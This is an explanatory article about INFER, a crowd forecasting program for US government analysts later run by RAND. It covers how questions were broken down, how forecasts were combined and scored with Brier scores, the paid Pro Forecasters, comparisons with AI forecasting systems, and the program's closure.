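INFER relied more on discussion. In 2023 it held workshops at which experts from inside and outside government helped break down questions about Iran. It also broke down possible disruptions to semiconductor supply chains, according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023). That year it tried out a heatmap showing which way each signal was pushing the larger issue, so analysts could at least object if they disagreed with the assumed direction. But INFER's reviews of 2022 and 2023 describe no test of whether its drivers and signals, taken together, pointed to the right strategic outcome. Such a test would have been slow, since some questions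 looked ten years or more ahead.

Researchers were developing better ways to choose signals. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with questions about AI and analyzed their "value of information", roughly how much someone could expect an answer to change their view of the larger question. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman later built this into a RAND and Metaculus method, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. The method uses value of information to filter questions and returns to the decomposition when a result contradicts an important assumption. This addresses the weakness directly, although the people filtering the questions still have to estimate how informative each signal will be.

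### Combining the forecasts

INFER was a prediction poll that asked participants to give reasons for their probabilities. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the crowd forecast was at first the plain mean of all individual forecasts. If three people said 80, 65 and 90 percent, the crowd forecast would be about 78 percent.

A plain mean is easy to explain, but it counts a careless forecaster as much as an excellent one. INFER planned to give more weight to forecasters with good records. ARLIS cited IARPA-funded research in which weighting and similar techniques improved accuracy by as much as 30 percent. RAND's archive shows the results of a "primary aggregation method" for each question without explaining the method, so some of the crowd forecasts quoted here may not be plain means.

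### Brier scores and relative Brier scores

The platform scored forecasts with the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. On the two-sided scale, the errors for all possible answers are added up:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer proves correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to "yes" and the crowd gives 60 percent.

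| Result | Forecaster at 80% | Crowd at 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | −0.24 |
| No | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | +0.56 |

The difference is the relative Brier score, and a score below zero means the forecaster beat the crowd. Comparing forecasters with the crowd on the same questions keeps them from climbing the rankings by answering only the easy ones.

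The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. In this example, the bold forecaster loses more than twice as much on a "no" as they gain on a "yes". Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts, because someone who believes the chance is 70 percent gets the best expected score by entering 70.

Some sites use a one-sided scale for yes-or-no questions, which halves all these numbers. INFER's FAQ did not specify a scale, but on the leaderboard in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, one person had a relative score of −0.76 from a single question. If it was a yes-or-no question, a score that low would be possible on the one-sided scale only if the crowd had given the correct answer a probability of 13 percent or less. On the two-sided scale, it would be possible at 38 percent or less. Several other people had scores below −0.59 from one question, so the two-sided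 scale is more likely.

The FAQ was also vague about how scores were averaged over time. According to the FAQ, only a person's last forecast of the day counted, which suggests daily scoring. Good Judgment Open, another site on Cultivate's software, carried each forecast forward until the person updated it, scored every day on which they had an active forecast, and averaged the daily scores. INFER probably did something similar. Under that rule, someone whose forecast is right from March scores better than someone who switches to the right forecast in December.

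The crowd forecast two of the AI signals badly. Under the two-sided formula, its final forecast scored 0.99 on the US rank in AI skills and 1.06 on the PhD question, worse than the 0.75 and 0.80 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the available answers. It scored an excellent 0.10 on the journal articles.

### Questions on AI, chips, quantum computing and synthetic biology

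INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) lists the program's focus areas for 2022 as microelectronics, synthetic biology, the global AI race and US competitiveness in AI. Most of the AI questions concerned things that somebody already counted, such as patents, publications and skills. This made them easy to settle but, as the competitiveness case suggests, sometimes hard to interpret. In 2023 the crowd also forecast more newsworthy events, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public that year, which it did not do.

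The chip questions ranged more widely. In 2022, INFER asked which semiconductor company would have the highest revenue that year, and the crowd strongly favored Samsung over Intel, according to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*. INFER also sent alerts when the crowd changed its mind about new chip factories in Europe and about chip production in China. In March 2023, it asked whether US allies would join new American export controls on advanced chips.

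In one of its busiest chip questions, INFER asked whether an emergency would shut a TSMC factory in Taiwan for at least a day by March 31, 2024. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and INFER cited an estimate that Taiwan had 92 percent of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. The question drew 634 forecasts from 107 people. The crowd's forecast was 0 percent when the question closed, and there was no such shutdown.

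This question is a much better signal than the PhD question, because a shutdown would directly disrupt the supply chain. It is less useful as a test of forecasting skill, because the final forecast of 0 percent was easy to make on the last day, when almost no time was left for a shutdown to happen. An analyst planning for disruption would care more about the forecast from the previous spring.

INFER added synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for practical uses, as a topic in August 2022. It started with energy, where it expected the field to affect both competitiveness and national security. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog* lists questions on algae-based fuels, biofuel funding, thermoplastics and plant-based food. In November 2022, INFER added questions on quantum computing, which it thought could affect the future of AI, to its topic on the global AI race.

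### The Google and Phoenix Challenge exercises

In 2023 INFER worked with three outside groups on technology questions. It shared questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet with Cosmic Bazaar, the UK government's forecasting program, to compare the two crowds, but INFER's review of the year gave no results. It also ran an exercise with the AI industry, Mission: AI Advancement, from May 16 to July 31. INFER promised that industry strategists would forecast too, and that 10 to 15 of its own participants, chosen at random, could meet them online. Three of those participants would win $250 each. Every forecast earned another entry in the draw, according to INFER's *Mission* (2023), so the prizes rewarded activity rather than accuracy.

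The industry partner was Google. At the end of the year, INFER reported that some of its forecasters had met with Google's to exchange views and forecasting practices. It gave no figures comparing the two groups, so the exercise doesn't show whether people in the industry are better at forecasting AI.

The Phoenix Challenge, an information operations series that ARLIS leads for the Pentagon, met at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in June 2023. A speaker there wanted forecasts of how AI would affect disinformation. Attendees answered six questions in a survey a few days before the event, and INFER's crowd forecast the same questions on its website.

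In *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials on AI and disinformation*, Frick (2023) reports that INFER's crowd gave lower probabilities than the attendees on all six questions. The crowd put the chance of more government bans on AI models at 36 percent, against 54 percent among attendees. For platforms adopting digital provenance, technology that tracks where an image came from, the figures were 29 and 42 percent. The crowd doubted both that AI would cause rapid change and that anyone would respond to it quickly.

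The two groups' reasons were more alike than their estimates. Both thought that privacy concerns could lead to bans and that slow policymaking could prevent them. Attendees also mentioned job losses, which INFER's forecasters did not emphasize. That difference may be more useful to an analyst than the 18-point gap, because it suggests something specific to investigate.

Frick suggested that the crowd might have been cautious because forecasting teaches people that major changes are uncommon. That is plausible, but the groups differed in more than their expertise. Attendees filled in a survey, while INFER's forecasters could read one another's arguments and revise their answers, and some had been selected for past accuracy. At least one question ran until June 2024, so nobody at the seminar could yet tell which group was more accurate.

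## INFER's forecasters, government users and accuracy, and its end under RAND

A few dozen paid people made most of INFER's forecasts in 2022, although it had more than 2,500 users at the end of that year. Just over 900 of those users were active. Only 450 had an accuracy rank for the season, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The rest had probably not forecast any question that had resolved.

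| Season | Forecasts | People with an accuracy rank | Pro Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 33,000 | 450 | 86 |
| 2023 | About 43,000 | 375 | 85 |
| 2024 | 32,565 | 167, possibly before the season ended | 50 |

The total for 2023 is an estimate, because INFER reported only that it had received 30 percent more forecasts than the year before and that each forecaster had made 36 percent more on average. These figures mean that the number of forecasters fell by about 4 percent, and that the increase came from more forecasts per person. In 2024, the year of the move to RAND, activity dropped by about a quarter, going by the count in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

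### Paid forecasters, team leads and students

INFER chose its Pro Forecasters for their past performance and paid them to forecast regularly. In 2022 they made up less than a tenth of the active forecasters but made nearly 20,000 forecasts, about 60 percent of the total. INFER also offered them private sessions with current and former officials, and some took a trial class in open-source research. Although the program advised American intelligence analysts, its 85 Pros in 2023 came from 26 countries.

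Team Leads received a smaller payment to recruit a team and run it for the season. INFER filled ten of these positions in 2022, and by the next year the recruits made up 30 percent of its active forecasters. The teams competed for six months in a tournament called the Future Bowl, on subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and sanctions on Russia. INFER reported "hundreds of forecasts" from the tournament, few for a site that received tens of thousands that year. The Team Leads seem to have been better at recruiting people than at getting them to make many forecasts.

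The Future Bowl grew out of a 2022 student tournament for members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Students from more than 11 universities took part, including Stanford, Cambridge, Yale and Delhi.

RAND later ran its own student tournament with Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It opened on October 1, 2025, with $10,000 in prizes for undergraduates and a one-year place among RAND's Pro Forecasters. RAND had closed the forecasting program by August 2026, so no winner could have spent a full year on its platform.

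### What government readers received

INFER described its government partners only in broad terms, as parts of the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the State Department and "other areas of government". It named one office, the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, but only as the host or guest of a session with the Pros, which doesn't show that the bureau used the forecasts.

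The partners got quarterly reports on INFER's focus areas, with the probabilities, any changes in the trend and the forecasters' reasons. Besides the alerts about chips, they got alerts in 2022 about protests and riots in Russia and about the Brothers of Italy party's prospects in that September's election.

According to INFER, officials found forecasters' reasons at least as valuable as their probabilities. This is believable, since many officials in earlier interviews saw little use for a bare number. INFER encouraged forecasters to write reasons and added a box for explaining why they might be wrong. Analysts could not easily read thousands of these comments, so in 2023 INFER began using language models to summarize them, including in an October report on Iran's nuclear program.

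The Iran work is the best evidence that officials put real effort into INFER. Experts from the intelligence and defense agencies came to the 2023 workshops on Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon and its influence over armed groups in the region. These experts had demanding jobs, so they probably wouldn't have helped to write forecasting questions unless they were interested in the answers.

It is much harder to show that the answers changed anything. In their reviews of 2022, 2023 and 2024, INFER and RAND did not name any decision that a forecast had influenced. Some uses may be classified, and an official can take a probability into account without writing it down. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, proposed a formal review of how forecasts had affected decisions. INFER and RAND published no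 such review.

### The promised government sites

In June 2022, Ciocca and colleagues expected INFER to add two platforms for staff of civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community later that year, alongside its public site. They wrote that the National Intelligence Council would host a classified platform. They also listed INFER as a program of the council, although ARLIS and Cultivate Labs ran it.

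In December 2022, INFER promised an internal site for the whole US government in 2023. Its review of that year did not mention one. When the program moved to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified government sites as a goal.

There is no public sign that any of these sites opened. A classified one could have, but the Federation of American Scientists' memo makes this less likely. It urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, and suggested that RAND's program could host a new pilot. That request would be odd if the intelligence agencies already had a working INFER site.

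Britain had built such a platform, Cosmic Bazaar, launched in 2020. By April 2021 it had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries, and by November the total had reached 19,000. The only reward was a place in the rankings, so the Americans' problem was not a lack of money for prizes.

Ciocca and colleagues had asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74 percent. The researchers thought this optimism probably reflected Cosmic Bazaar's success and the coming launch of the INFER platforms. INFER has since ended, but the ten-year window runs until 2032, so the government may still adopt a different platform in that time.

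### How accurate the forecasts were

INFER's main evidence of accuracy was the record of its Pros. In 2022 they had a relative Brier score of −0.779 (a score below zero is better than the crowd's). In 2023 INFER reported that the Pros had improved their relative score by 0.447, and RAND reported that they beat the crowd again in 2024.

These scores are probably running totals, which would explain why they look like large margins. RAND described the 2024 score as cumulative, with each resolved question moving it up or down. Some season scores were also too large to be averages. *Team achievements*, the forecasting team Samotsvety's account of its own record, gives the team's 2021 season score as −3.259, but nobody can beat the crowd by more than 2 on a single question, even on the two-sided scale.

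If the Pros' score was a total, their advantage on each question was small. They forecast on 233 questions in 2022. If 100 of those had resolved by the time of the review, a total of −0.779 would come to about −0.008 per question, roughly what a forecaster gains by saying 81 percent when the crowd says 80 and the event happens.

The 2023 figure of 0.447 also becomes less impressive. INFER presented it as a rise in accuracy over the season, but a running total keeps falling as long as the Pros stay ahead of the crowd, whether or not they improve.

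However, the comparison understates the Pros' skill, because their own forecasts counted toward the crowd's. Suppose the Pros say 80 percent, everyone else says 60, and the Pros have 60 percent of the weight, in line with their share of the year's forecasts. The crowd's forecast is then 72 percent. The Pros differ from the other forecasters by 20 points, but the comparison measures a gap of only eight.

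In 2021, when the program was still called Foretell, the Pros scored −0.267, far behind Samotsvety's three-person team. Several other people in the Samotsvety group later became INFER Pros.

Even a perfect comparison of the Pros with the crowd would not show whether the crowd was accurate, which is what a government reader most needs to know. If the crowd gives a 10 percent chance to an event that then happens, and the Pros give it 20 percent, the Pros get an excellent relative score even though their forecast would have misled readers.

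The crowd did well on some individual questions. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States* (2022), about the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the final forecast from 62 forecasters gave the correct range a probability of 83 percent. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026), which attracted 27 forecasters, the final forecast gave the correct range 76 percent. Like the final TSMC forecast, though, these came when only the publication of the results was still to come.

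### Comparisons with AI forecasters

Research on AI forecasting can provide an outside test of INFER's crowd, because researchers use questions from public sites to compare machines with people. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used questions from five sites, including INFER. Their system searched for news published before a chosen date, gave summaries to versions of GPT-4, and combined six forecasts into one. They compared this forecast with the human crowd's on the same date, using up to five dates for each question.

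Over all 914 test questions, the human crowds were more accurate than the system, with a Brier score of 0.149 against 0.179. These scores use the one-sided scale, on which always answering 50 percent gets 0.25. On the INFER questions, the system was more accurate, scoring 0.247 against 0.310 for INFER's crowd, which did worse than if it had always answered 50 percent.

This result comes from only four questions, so it is weak evidence that the crowd forecast poorly. The standard error of the crowd's score, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, was 0.086, and the crowd scored less than one standard error worse than a permanent forecast of 50 percent. Halawi and colleagues also counted how often the system and the crowd leaned toward the right answer. The system did so 60 percent of the time and the crowd 53.3 percent, consistent with nine and eight correct forecasts out of 15.

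An older benchmark, Autocast, combined questions from INFER, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Halawi and colleagues report that the human crowds picked the right answer 92.8 percent of the time, while the best AI system at first managed 65.4 percent. This test was much larger and the humans did much better on it, but the result mixes INFER's crowd with two others.

AI systems have improved greatly since then. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so no model could have seen the answers in training. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on this test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best models could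 not compete with the best human forecasters.

BenWilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that human professionals still narrowly led the bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions. Most of these were specialized systems, and Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them.

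None of these comparisons tested INFER's crowd against the 2026 systems. But the Pros mainly produced probabilities for clearly defined events, and a government office can now get probabilities of similar quality from an AI system without paying dozens of people or waiting for them to answer. Alexander lists conditional forecasts (the chance of one event if another happens) among the abilities AI has yet to demonstrate. Analysts would have needed such forecasts to connect INFER's signals to a strategic question.

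### RAND takes over

RAND and Cultivate Labs became partners in February 2024, and RAND relaunched the program under its own name that September. By then Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from 2021 was probably running out. RAND was also a natural place for the program because its chief executive was Jason Matheny, whose Georgetown center had started Foretell.

The main change was in who used the forecasts. INFER had pitched crowd forecasting directly to government offices, while RAND could use the forecasts in its own research for the government. Its researchers asked the crowd about security and democratic government in Africa, and about how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 election. One US government customer, which RAND did not name, wanted forecasts on trouble spots such as Syria and the South China Sea. RAND also hired six Pros to work with its analysts and teach them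 forecasting.

In the best-documented project, RAND studied whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The crowd answered two questions, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative:

- whether a Chinese organization would produce a deep-ultraviolet machine able to handle at least 140 wafers an hour before January 1, 2026
- whether one would produce or sell a more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machine able to handle at least 90 wafers an hour before January 1, 2030

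RAND did not score these questions, because its researchers cared about the longer term. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* later compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's views. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), and both groups identified similar factors.

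The summary dates the report to May 2026, when only the first of the two deadlines had passed. If RAND judged accuracy by these questions, it had only one outcome to use, and the more accurate group was the one that gave that outcome a higher probability. The agreement about the factors is probably a more useful finding than the difference in accuracy.

### The closure and the archive

In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the program the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). A year later, its researchers were still working on how to get intelligence analysts to use forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presented forecasting as a supplement to methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning.

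The program had ended by August 2026, but RAND does not appear to have published a closing date or a reason. The platform was still running that spring, since the question on ASML's income closed on April 1 and RAND resolved it on April 16. Falling participation and better AI forecasters are both plausible explanations for the closure, but RAND has not confirmed either.

A read-only website is all that remains of the program. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts there over seven seasons, going back to Foretell. It published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. INFER's and RAND's yearly question counts don't fit the total of 409, possibly because they counted long-running questions in more than one year.

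For each scored question, the archive has the outcome and a chart of the crowd's daily forecasts. An outside researcher could use these to calculate how accurate the crowd was, both months before each deadline and on the last day. The archive does not show individual forecasts, and the comments are no longer available. Forecasters had written 183,752 explanations of their reasoning, reportedly the part of INFER that its government readers valued most.
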